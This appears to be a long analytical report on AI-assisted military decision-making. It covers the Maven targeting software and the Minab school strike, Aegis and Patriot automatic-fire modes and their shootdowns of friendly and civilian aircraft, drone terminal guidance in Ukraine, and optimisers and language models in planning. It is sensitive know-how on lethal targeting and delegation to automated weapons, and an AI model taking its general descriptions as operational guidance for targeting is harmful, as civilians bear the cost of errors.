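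Staff approved the opening targets before the war, so the relevant review time is the time they had then. The New Indian Express, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. In earlier conflicts, preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each suited the operation's aims could take hours, but with Maven much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

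General Caine's remark about months and years of planning seems to contradict this, but both can be true if the military collected the targets over many years and made the final checks in a few days.

### How a school stayed on the target list

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Bloomberg's September 2026 article gives the fullest explanation of how the school became a target. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials, some of them familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays the article at length. The Los Angeles Times and the New York Times separately reported some of the same failures, though all of these accounts may rely on some of the same anonymous sources.

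The Pentagon does not appear to have published the investigation. Officials described it as nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

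The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. An IRGC naval installation remained less than 100 yards away. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and posted on social media.

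In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the database went on listing the site as an IRGC facility. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

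Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming opening attack then left less time to finalise targets. The military loaded the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

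Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who will be there and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. None of them reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, commercial images had already shown a playground for months. The staff's images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or somebody may have failed to recognise what was in them. The remedy depends on the cause, since newer images would solve the first problem but not the last.

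### What the UN investigators found

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the missile was a US Tomahawk aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Without that finding, the strike could have been explained as a missile that narrowly missed the naval base next door. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had suggested in March that the school's closeness to a military site was the main problem. The mission's finding and the Pentagon leaks both suggest instead that the US meant to hit the school building but had the wrong description of it.

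The U.N. fact-finding mission on Iran had no American account of how staff chose the target. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The mission could examine the site and the results of the strike, but this evidence provides little information about Maven. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The same mission accused Iran's own government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so bias against the United States is a weak explanation for its findings.

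The US government has only partly accepted the facts. The administration first tried to blame Iranian forces. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Sources differ on the number of dead. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and the headline of Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gave 175. Later counts are lower. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, and Shalev also reports an investigators' count of 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Because the later counts are close, about 156 is the best available figure. If the number of children is right, the strike killed more children than any other American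 targeting error this century.

### People, software and a missing job

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

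An earlier case suggests that this error can happen without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while aiming for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets still listed the embassy at its old address. Staff using paper files instead of Maven could also have sent a missile to the Minab school if they had relied on the same wrong entry for that site.

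But blaming people doesn't excuse how the military used the software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for data quality, and that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. At Minab, finding stale records was the government's job by Palantir's account, but some government staff thought the software did it. If both accounts are accurate, nobody was doing a step that everyone considered necessary, and every screen would have looked normal.

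This resembles an error of omission, but in the usual laboratory case the machine has an alarm that fails to go off. Maven apparently had no alarm for this kind of problem, so the lack of a warning was no evidence that all was well, yet it still reassured some staff. A written list of what the software does not check would be an easy safeguard, but it would have to appear on the reviewer's screen rather than in a contract.

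It is hard to tell how much the expectation contributed. Bloomberg's sources said "some personnel", and no account shows that these included the people who reviewed this school. Time pressure is also a limited explanation, because the entry was wrong for at least seven years and staff who reviewed the building in peacetime, with no war imminent, did not correct it either. More days in February would have helped only if someone had used them to look at new evidence.

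### Why the approvals missed it

The target went past analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. These five checks were not independent. Each group of reviewers received the site under the same description, and each approval gave the next reviewers another reason to believe that description. If the checks had been independent and each had missed one stale record in five, only about three stale records in 10,000 would have got past all of them.

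An approval also covers only the question the reviewer asked. A lawyer can correctly conclude that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target, and an officer can correctly confirm that the coordinates match the building. The approval click recorded agreement that the file supported a strike, not that anyone had established what the building was in February 2026.

Checking the site again using evidence from outside the target database would have caught the error. A recent satellite image would have shown the playground, and a search for the school's name would have found its website. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, said in the article carried by Newswav that nobody verified what was happening on the ground. He had left the government before the war, according to ProPublica, so he spoke as an expert without first-hand knowledge.

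US targeting rules already include a similar optional step, called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Vetting would have caught the error only if the vetters had found the analyst's 2019 note or looked at the building again.

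Lack of time alone does not explain why no one made such a check. If comparing a recent image and a public map with the database takes ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. A full civilian-harm review, at half an hour per target, would take 500 hours. That is more than 62 eight-hour days for the one specialist left at Central Command, but a little over six for the earlier team of ten. The staff cuts therefore ruled out a full review of every target, but intelligence staff could still have done the shorter check themselves.

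Headquarters could also prioritize its checks, for example by starting with the oldest entries and with buildings where a mistake would kill the most people. An error rate of one wrong target in 1,000 would look excellent in any test of a targeting system, but one wrong target at Minab killed about 156 people. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. A fixed building can usually wait for another check, unless the whole opening attack depends on hitting it at once.

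### The re-review tools

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", in the words of a person familiar with the matter. The functions also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have found some anomalies, according to the same person. Some staff at Central Command had assumed that Maven did roughly this before the war.

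Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing database entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This makes sense because comparing thousands of entries with newer images is dull work that people do badly and software can do in bulk. It would also have an advantage over another human approval, since a map made by outsiders doesn't inherit the database's mistakes.

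The value of re-reviewing targets depends on which sources the new functions can search. At least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the new functions search only what is already in Maven, and the tool that held the 2019 note is not linked to it, they could re-review the Minab entry and find no inconsistency.

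The functions may also lead staff to check even less themselves. Staff used to assume without good reason that Maven looked for stale records, a habit that contributed to the problem, and now they have a good reason to assume it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries on a list are stale, reviewers working alone would find ten of them, and the tool finds 16. If reviewers checked the unflagged entries as carefully as before, they would find two of the remaining four. If they stopped checking, all four would stay on the list, but that is still fewer than the ten they would miss without the tool. A good tool can therefore be worth having even if it makes reviewers complacent. But if the tool found only eight and reviewers stopped checking, 12 stale entries would remain, two more than with no tool.

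Nobody outside the programme can tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, because "some anomalies" doesn't show how many stale records the tool missed or how many sound ones it flagged. The Pentagon could find out by testing the tool on a list that includes old entries for buildings known to have changed use. The Minab record as it stood on 27 February 2026 would be an obvious one to include.

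## Air defence and drones, where authority is delegated in advance

A ship under missile attack has no time to recheck a target, so air defence crews make much of the decision before any target appears. They use the oldest and most common military form of advance delegation, in which a commander sets which objects the software may fire at, where and for how long, and the software acts within those limits.

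### The time budget

A crew's time to decide is whatever remains of the missile's flight once the other steps have taken their share:

**decision time = distance ÷ speed − tracking and launch − interceptor's flight**

The distance runs from first detection to the point where the interceptor must hit. The curve of the earth hides a missile skimming the waves until it is perhaps 27 km from a ship's radar. If the interceptor must hit it at least 3 km away, that leaves 24 km. The first two rows of the table use invented but plausible figures. The third uses the recorded flight of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and assumes the same 15 seconds for tracking and launch.

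| Incoming object | Distance | Speed | Flight time | Tracking and launch | Interceptor's flight | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 24 km | 300 m/s | 80 s | 15 s | 5 s | 60 s |
| Supersonic missile | 24 km | 900 m/s | 27 s | 15 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| Flight 655 | 72 km | 169 m/s | 428 s | 15 s | 19 s | 394 s |

Seven seconds is too short for an operator to report to a captain and get an answer. A minute is enough for one subsonic missile, but ten arriving together would leave six seconds each, or less if the captain wants time for a second shot in case the first misses. Approving each shot can therefore fail when there are too many missiles, as well as when they are too fast.

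For Flight 655, the formula gives the whole crew more than six minutes. The captain first heard of a possible threat only three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and his commander later judged that the captain had under a minute to decide. Passing reports from one person to the next can use up much of the crew's time.

### Operating modes and limits

The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes and the Army's Patriot both let a crew choose how much control to give the software. In manual mode, the software displays objects, and people pick the target and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and proposes an engagement, and a person fires. In automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets the rules already entered unless somebody stops it.

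One ship can use several modes at once. Of the Vincennes's two close-in guns for last-ditch defence, one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. The long-range missiles could be fired only after the captain turned a key. These details come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

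According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers distinguish between types of missile, predict where each will land and display the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded radio queries that friendly aircraft should answer. So even in semi-automatic mode, the operator mostly sees a finished classification.

Suppose a captain allows automatic fire for the next two hours at anything that approaches from the north below 100 metres, flies faster than 280 metres a second and does not identify itself as friendly. The order limits the duration, the zone and the type of object. Flight 655 was flying at about 197 metres a second and 4,000 metres up when the missiles hit it, so under an order like this the crew would have had to decide whether to fire. They would also have had to make that decision for any real fighter attacking from that height.

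Commanders also set a *weapons control status*. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. In crowded airspace, an unidentified object may well be an airliner, and crews may fire at it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

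With these settings in place, the captain has to imagine what else could fit the rule during those two hours, such as a friendly jet returning low and fast, and decide when to switch the mode off. An operator who notices a wrong launch may be too late to stop that interceptor, but can stop the next one. Good reasons to suspend automatic fire include a lost link to other radars, friendly aircraft entering the zone, or a classification that makes no sense.

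### Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats in the Strait of Hormuz. One of its main guns had jammed, and the captain was turning the ship so hard that books fell off desks in the combat centre. Flight 655, bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed towards the ship.

The identification operator briefly received a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the receiver set to the airport's range for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He reported a possible F-14, and the label spread. An officer called out that it might be a commercial plane, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

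In the last minute, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis had recorded it climbing continuously. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the number on the console in front of him, and the large shared screens couldn't show altitude. The captain turned the key when the plane was about ten nautical miles away, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

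Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. Three other crew members also believed that the plane was descending, but the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached this view independently. The unanswered radio warnings strengthened the crew's suspicion. Silence was weak evidence, though, because some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14", and the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

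*What is Human in Judgment?* goes further than the inquiry supports in claiming that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner. Aegis recorded the plane's height, speed and transponder code correctly, but the military's top officer, Admiral William Crowe, wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. A crew member entered the first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", as the plane crossed the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14. The code, 6760, was in the mode that airliners use, but any aircraft can transmit in that mode. The crew therefore had no machine identification to reject, but they misread or didn't look at correct data that pointed towards an airliner.

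The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought the captain would have had to treat any "assumed enemy" aircraft as he would an F-14, and the captain never received proof that this one was harmless. If Crowe is right, the default label did more damage than any misreading. The crew member apparently applied that label under a standing rule, whose text censors removed from the published report.

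The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This supports a better display and a second look at the console, but not necessarily automatic fire. A system set to fire at every unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles would also have destroyed the airliner.

The evidence could be read differently, and on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the plane no threat. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight. Their task was easier because the Sides wasn't fighting small boats and the plane wasn't heading towards it. Nobody on the Vincennes seems to have heard their view.

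The US military was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution about its verdict that nobody was culpable. The finding that the plane was climbing is better supported, since it comes from the ship's tapes and agrees with testimony from the Sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that this finding also contradicted Crowe's first public account, in which the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

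### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, Patriot crews in the invasion of Iraq made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong classification from the machine. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that commanders had assigned Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

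The system still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The limit on object type didn't protect them, because the software's own classification determined which objects fell within the limit. "Weapons tight" might not have helped either, because a crew that believed the label would think it had identified a hostile missile.

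*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one.

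Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but according to Hawley, training and procedures did not account for this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An official inquiry that Hawley quotes described the Army's culture as one of "trusting the system without question". Crews who followed their training were therefore poorly placed to act as a safeguard. Hawley traces this to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, when they automated functions and left the operators with the remaining tasks.

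The coded friend-or-foe system also worked very badly, as it had in exercises, and weak data links could leave a battery "very much alone". Neither the Vincennes crew nor the Patriot crews had a second source to check their picture against. Giving people more control would address the Patriot error but might make an error like the one on the Vincennes more likely. A reliable view from another radar could help prevent both.

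The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would need the largely automatic design. In Iraq, nine missiles came in 30 days, and none caused damage. The design had done the job it was built for, but the crews were using settings suited to a heavy missile attack in a campaign with very few missiles. An alternative would have been to require the crew's approval by default and allow automatic fire for a short period after a missile warning, at some risk of switching too late.

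### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have also delegated authority in advance to small drones. The most common form is *terminal guidance*, which takes over at the end of an attack. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it, and software then keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image until impact.

Jamming is the main reason to put this software on board. A drone's radio link tends to weaken as it drops towards the target, where hills and buildings block the signal and the defender's jammers are often close by. The pilot then loses control just when accuracy matters most. An onboard tracker doesn't need the link. A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone is an alternative to automation. It also defeats radio jamming and keeps the pilot in control to the end, but it limits range and can snag or break.

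How much the pilot delegates depends on when the software takes over. At 100 km an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A pilot who marks a vehicle at that distance has chosen the target, but the software can't detect a civilian walking up to it in the meantime. The pilot delegates far more if the drone loses its link, searches an area for ten minutes and selects a vehicle itself, though both kinds of drone might be sold as "AI-guided".

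The second drone relies on *target recognition*, which is harder than following something a person has already found. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk estimated, without citing a test result, that camouflage caused the loss of more than half the targets. His estimate fits how recognition models work, since a net over a gun hides the outline the model learned. Camouflage matters less to a tracker once the pilot has marked the gun, though the tracker can switch to a similar shape beside it. There are few independent figures on how often either problem occurs, and makers have a reason to publish their successful flights.

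Interception is the part of drone warfare most like what Patriot does. After radar or an observer finds an incoming attack drone, a pilot flies a small interceptor drone towards it, and software can steer the interceptor through the last stretch. Speed is less of a problem than with missiles. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 km, nearly as long as Flight 655 was in the air. One crew could consider one such drone carefully. But Russia has sent hundreds in a single night, and if 40 crossed the crew's sector together, the crew would have ten seconds for each.

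### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give another reason to delegate besides people being too slow. They argue that a person has only so much judgement to use in a given period. Fatigue, overload and emotional stress drain it, rest restores it, and experienced officers need less of it for the same decision. A commander who uses it all up on routine threats will make poor decisions when a hard one arrives.

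In their example, a commander can handle the current threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage in the rear. She could let software launch interceptors when preset triggers are met, or let it handle the whole targeting cycle, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Either would leave her free to focus on decisions such as whether to strike back.

By default, the philosophers advise against using an *opaque* system, one in which the user cannot follow how inputs lead to outputs. They say a commander should first try predictable software or hand the work to subordinates, and should delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise have too little capacity for judgement left for the decisions ahead. Even then, she shouldn't use the system unless she understands it well enough to set sensible limits.

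The argument is philosophical, with no measurements of how judgement is depleted or how much of it delegation preserves. It does fit the captain of the Vincennes, who was directing a gun battle, two other warships and a helicopter when the airliner appeared. He had already delegated the air picture, though to people rather than machines. Delegation frees attention but doesn't ensure that it goes where it is most needed. He gave his to the boats, which he considered the greater danger, and spent less than a minute on the hardest decision of the day, whether to fire on the aircraft.

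It also depends on the commander noticing that her judgement is weakening, which is harder when she is exhausted. Wood and Rebera answer that officers need the honesty and courage to admit their limits. A headquarters could rely less on officers' character by agreeing beforehand, while everyone is rested, how many incoming objects trigger automatic fire and at what hour a commander hands over.

Unused skills may also fade. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. Delegation could still protect crews' judgement if they used the time it saved to practise with airliners, friendly jets and ambiguous tracks, as the Vincennes inquiry proposed for the Navy.

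Mixed airspace is the hardest test of the argument. Over an empty sea, "stop incoming missiles" is a narrow task, because almost anything low, fast and closing is a missile. In the Gulf in 1988, 18 commercial routes crossed at least half of the navigable water, and more than 1,000 airliners a week used the area. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along the same routes and transmitted in civilian modes. A crew or its software had to work out who was flying each plane and why before it could stop a threat, and delegation was supposed to leave that kind of question to people.

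Ukraine is an easier case in one respect, since airliners stopped flying there in February 2022 and the object hit by mistake will often be a friendly drone. But Ukrainian crews also hunt attack drones from helicopters and light propeller planes, which fly at about the same speeds and heights as the drones. A software speed limit that prevents firing at fighter jets therefore won't protect these crews.

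A force can sometimes narrow the task again by separating the traffic. The Defense Science Board's return corridors would do this for friendly aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry proposed that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, and that US ships treat only those above that height as harmless. Flight 655 had clearance for 14,000 feet on its short trip to Dubai, so the rule would have required airlines to change how they flew. An attacker who learned the rule could also fly that high.

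## Planning and supply, where decisions take hours or days

A staff planning tomorrow's air raids has far more time to decide than a ship's crew under missile attack. People can read the whole plan before anyone acts on it, and software can help them write it, check it or try it out.

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, six planners at the US Army's European headquarters worked out options for positioning forces along NATO's eastern flank. Sometimes they had only a map and their own knowledge, according to War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College. Their first recommendations were often a "best guess" by a few well-educated, mid-ranking officers.

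### How a staff makes a plan

Armies teach their staffs a standard planning sequence, which the US Army calls the military decision-making process. Suppose a brigade has orders to hold a river crossing from Friday morning.

| Step | What the staff does | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the mission | Reads the order and divides up the time until Friday | Generate a summary of tasks and deadlines |
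| Analyse it | Lists what the brigade must do, what limits it and what the staff is assuming | Check the stated facts against current records |
| Develop courses of action | Sketches two or three different ways to reach and hold the crossing | Generate drafts; check fuel, distances and road capacity |
| Compare them | Plays each plan against likely enemy moves and scores the results | Simulate the movement and the fighting |
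| Decide | The commander chooses, changes or rejects a plan | Generate the detailed orders afterwards |

Software is most dependable at checking plans. For example, it can calculate whether 60 lorries can cross a bridge in an hour, which a tired officer may get wrong. Simulating a plan is harder because somebody has to assume how the enemy will respond. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes proposals for AI wargaming platforms to run these simulations for the staff, but a plan that wins in simulation may fail if the real enemy responds differently from what the designers assumed.

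Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, supports using AI in planning but objects to treating war as a calculation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* retells an old Pentagon joke about this, in which officials in 1967 feed every number they have into a computer, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and come back after the weekend to the answer "You won in 1965." Gallitelli argues that morale, surprise and the enemy's reactions are hard to include in such a calculation.

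### Getting shells to the guns

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two planning jobs that they think software could transform. The systems they propose don't exist yet, so the savings are estimates.

The simpler case is ammunition for artillery. Staff forecast what the guns will fire, find out what each unit has left, write an order, and plan how to move the shells forward. Units report their stocks on a form with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planners then check the figures by phone, email and chat, and keep the results in spreadsheets.

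Maven already has the list of planned targets, which is a good basis for the forecast. If it also had live data on stock levels, lorries, drivers and road conditions, it could keep the draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. If a road closed, the staff could ask for a new plan instead of reworking the old one by hand.

Parcel companies solve a similar problem every day, which is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the software achievable. The comparison has limits, since military convoys can be ambushed for their cargo and the units they supply may move twice a day to avoid counter-fire. The Army is working separately on finding routes off-road and under threat.

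### The 72-hour air plan

The air tasking cycle is a bigger job, often with hundreds of targets, and takes 72 hours. Commanders spend the first 12 hours turning their guidance into a directive. Staff begin matching targets with weapons and aircraft 48 hours before flying starts, while the ranked target list is still being decided, and lock the list 12 hours later. After matching, they take six hours to write the orders, which leaves the squadrons 12 hours to prepare.

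Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. Because of the overlap, those steps occupy only 48 hours on the clock, so even if software made them instant, the cycle would still take 24 hours unless commanders and squadrons also worked faster.

The likely saving is smaller. The paper estimates that assigning and scheduling aircraft could take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. If it took three hours and reviewing the finished orders took one, the cycle would shrink to 52 to 58 hours, not counting any time saved on the target list. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, but the Air Force's 2024 manual still has the same overall timeline.

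The ability to change a plan late may matter more than the hours saved. Adding a target to a locked list means taking an aircraft from another mission. That mission may then need a different escort, tanker or take-off time, and each change can disrupt others. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the paper's authors watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. Software can work through such changes quickly and show planners the alternatives.

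A shared system could also prevent some mistakes. Staff have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If staff add a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single current list would reduce that danger. But if planners can add targets a few hours before take-off, the late additions will get less scrutiny unless commanders set aside time to review them.

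Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't expect software to reliably plan the attack on each target. The choice of weapon depends on whether the commander wants to close a building for a week or destroy what's inside it. They would leave that judgement to experienced officers and use software to gather the facts those officers need.

### The missing pilot qualification

Sharing those facts is the main obstacle. Armed forces have spent two decades learning to share live intelligence about the enemy and the locations of their own units, but they have made little progress on sharing routine information, such as which lorry has a driver or which aircraft needs a part.

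In the paper's example, a target requires four missiles that only specially qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two pilots to fly them. The plan still depends on whether those pilots are qualified, and that information is in the squadron's own files, so somebody has to call and ask.

If the software treats the missing entry as a "no", it may reject a workable mission and send another squadron from farther away. If it treats the entry as a "yes", the squadron may not discover the error until it reads its orders, 12 hours before flying. Marking the entry as unknown and asking the squadron is safer, but a planner with hundreds of such questions has to go back to making phone calls.

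Small error rates add up because each mission depends on many records. Suppose a mission needs ten facts about aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel, and each record has a 98 percent chance of being right. If the errors are unrelated, all ten will be right about 82 percent of the time. In a plan with 200 missions, about 37 would have at least one wrong record.

Units may keep their data to themselves because they worry that outsiders will misread it, ignore its limits or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and in January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered its branches to catalogue their data and open up access. An order can force a squadron to connect its files, but someone there still has to update them after every training flight. A database showing which aircraft can't fly would also be valuable to an enemy who broke into it.

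### Optimisers and language models

Two very different kinds of software can produce a plan. An *optimiser* searches for the best plan under constraints that people have stated. In a simple version of the air problem, let x(a,t) be 1 if aircraft a goes to target t and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(t) be the value that planners give the target. The optimiser then has to

**maximise the sum of v(t) × x(a,t) over all aircraft and targets**

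while sending each aircraft to at most one target, each target at most one aircraft, and no aircraft beyond its range. Even ten aircraft and ten targets allow 3.6 million complete pairings. An optimiser can discard whole groups of these without examining each one, and for many problems it can prove that no better plan exists.

The optimiser's "best" plan is best for the goal it was given. Suppose a depot has 300 shells for three batteries, which need 200, 150 and 100. If the staff ask for the smallest total shortage, the optimiser can supply the first and third batteries in full and send the second nothing. The total shortage is then 150 shells, the smallest possible. If the staff ask it to give the worst-supplied battery as large a share of its need as possible, each battery gets two-thirds of what it needs. Both plans are optimal, and the choice between them depends on whether the commander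 can accept having one battery unable to fire.

An optimiser usually fails because people have described the problem badly. It will send lorries over a weak bridge if nobody entered the weight limit, and it will maximise a poor measure of success just as it would a good one. Gallitelli's example of a poor measure is the body count in Vietnam. American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of US commanders thought the count was an effective measure. An optimiser set to maximise the number of targets hit would similarly favour easy targets over important ones.

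A *language model* drafts a plausible plan by producing text that fits its instructions and the material it learned from. A commander can tell it to keep the hospital road open and avoid provoking a neighbouring state, without writing either as an equation. It can also suggest an approach that the staff hadn't considered. But the basic method doesn't guarantee that the plan is feasible. A draft may use the same tanker twice or include a road that doesn't exist, and these errors are worded as confidently as the correct parts. The same request may also produce a different plan the next time.

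Optimisers and language models need different reviews. An optimiser's output will satisfy every constraint it was given, so a reviewer should concentrate on missing constraints, bad data and the goal. With a language model's draft, the reviewer also has to check the plan itself. A sensible combination is for the language model to turn the commander's words into constraints, a person to confirm them, and an optimiser to build the schedule. If the person misses a mistranslation, though, the optimiser will produce a feasible plan for the wrong task. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to see.

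*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) tested a language model's ability to draft whole courses of action. The system, from the US Army's research laboratory, received extracts from military doctrine along with the mission in text and images. It produced first drafts within seconds and revised them when a commander commented. Goecks compared it with a human expert and with programs that learn by trial and error, all playing a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. A game lets researchers carry out each plan and count the results, which they can't do with a real campaign, but it leaves out much of what ruins real plans, including late reports and exhausted crews.

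*MA-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark of operational planning by language models. Such tests are hard to score because a mission can have several good plans and no answer key. Another language model could judge the plans at low cost, but *MA-Bench* cites a paper titled "Large language models are not fair evaluators".

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known comparison with human planners is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials. Companies and military programmers build tools that each handle a small part of a battle manager's work, and operators try them in simulated fights in Las Vegas. In the first run, in spring 2025, the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense.

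The third run, that September, was the stress test in which 97 percent of one tool's plans were valid. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tasks that included long-range strikes and moving aircraft to other bases. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were valid. The machines were up to 90 percent faster.

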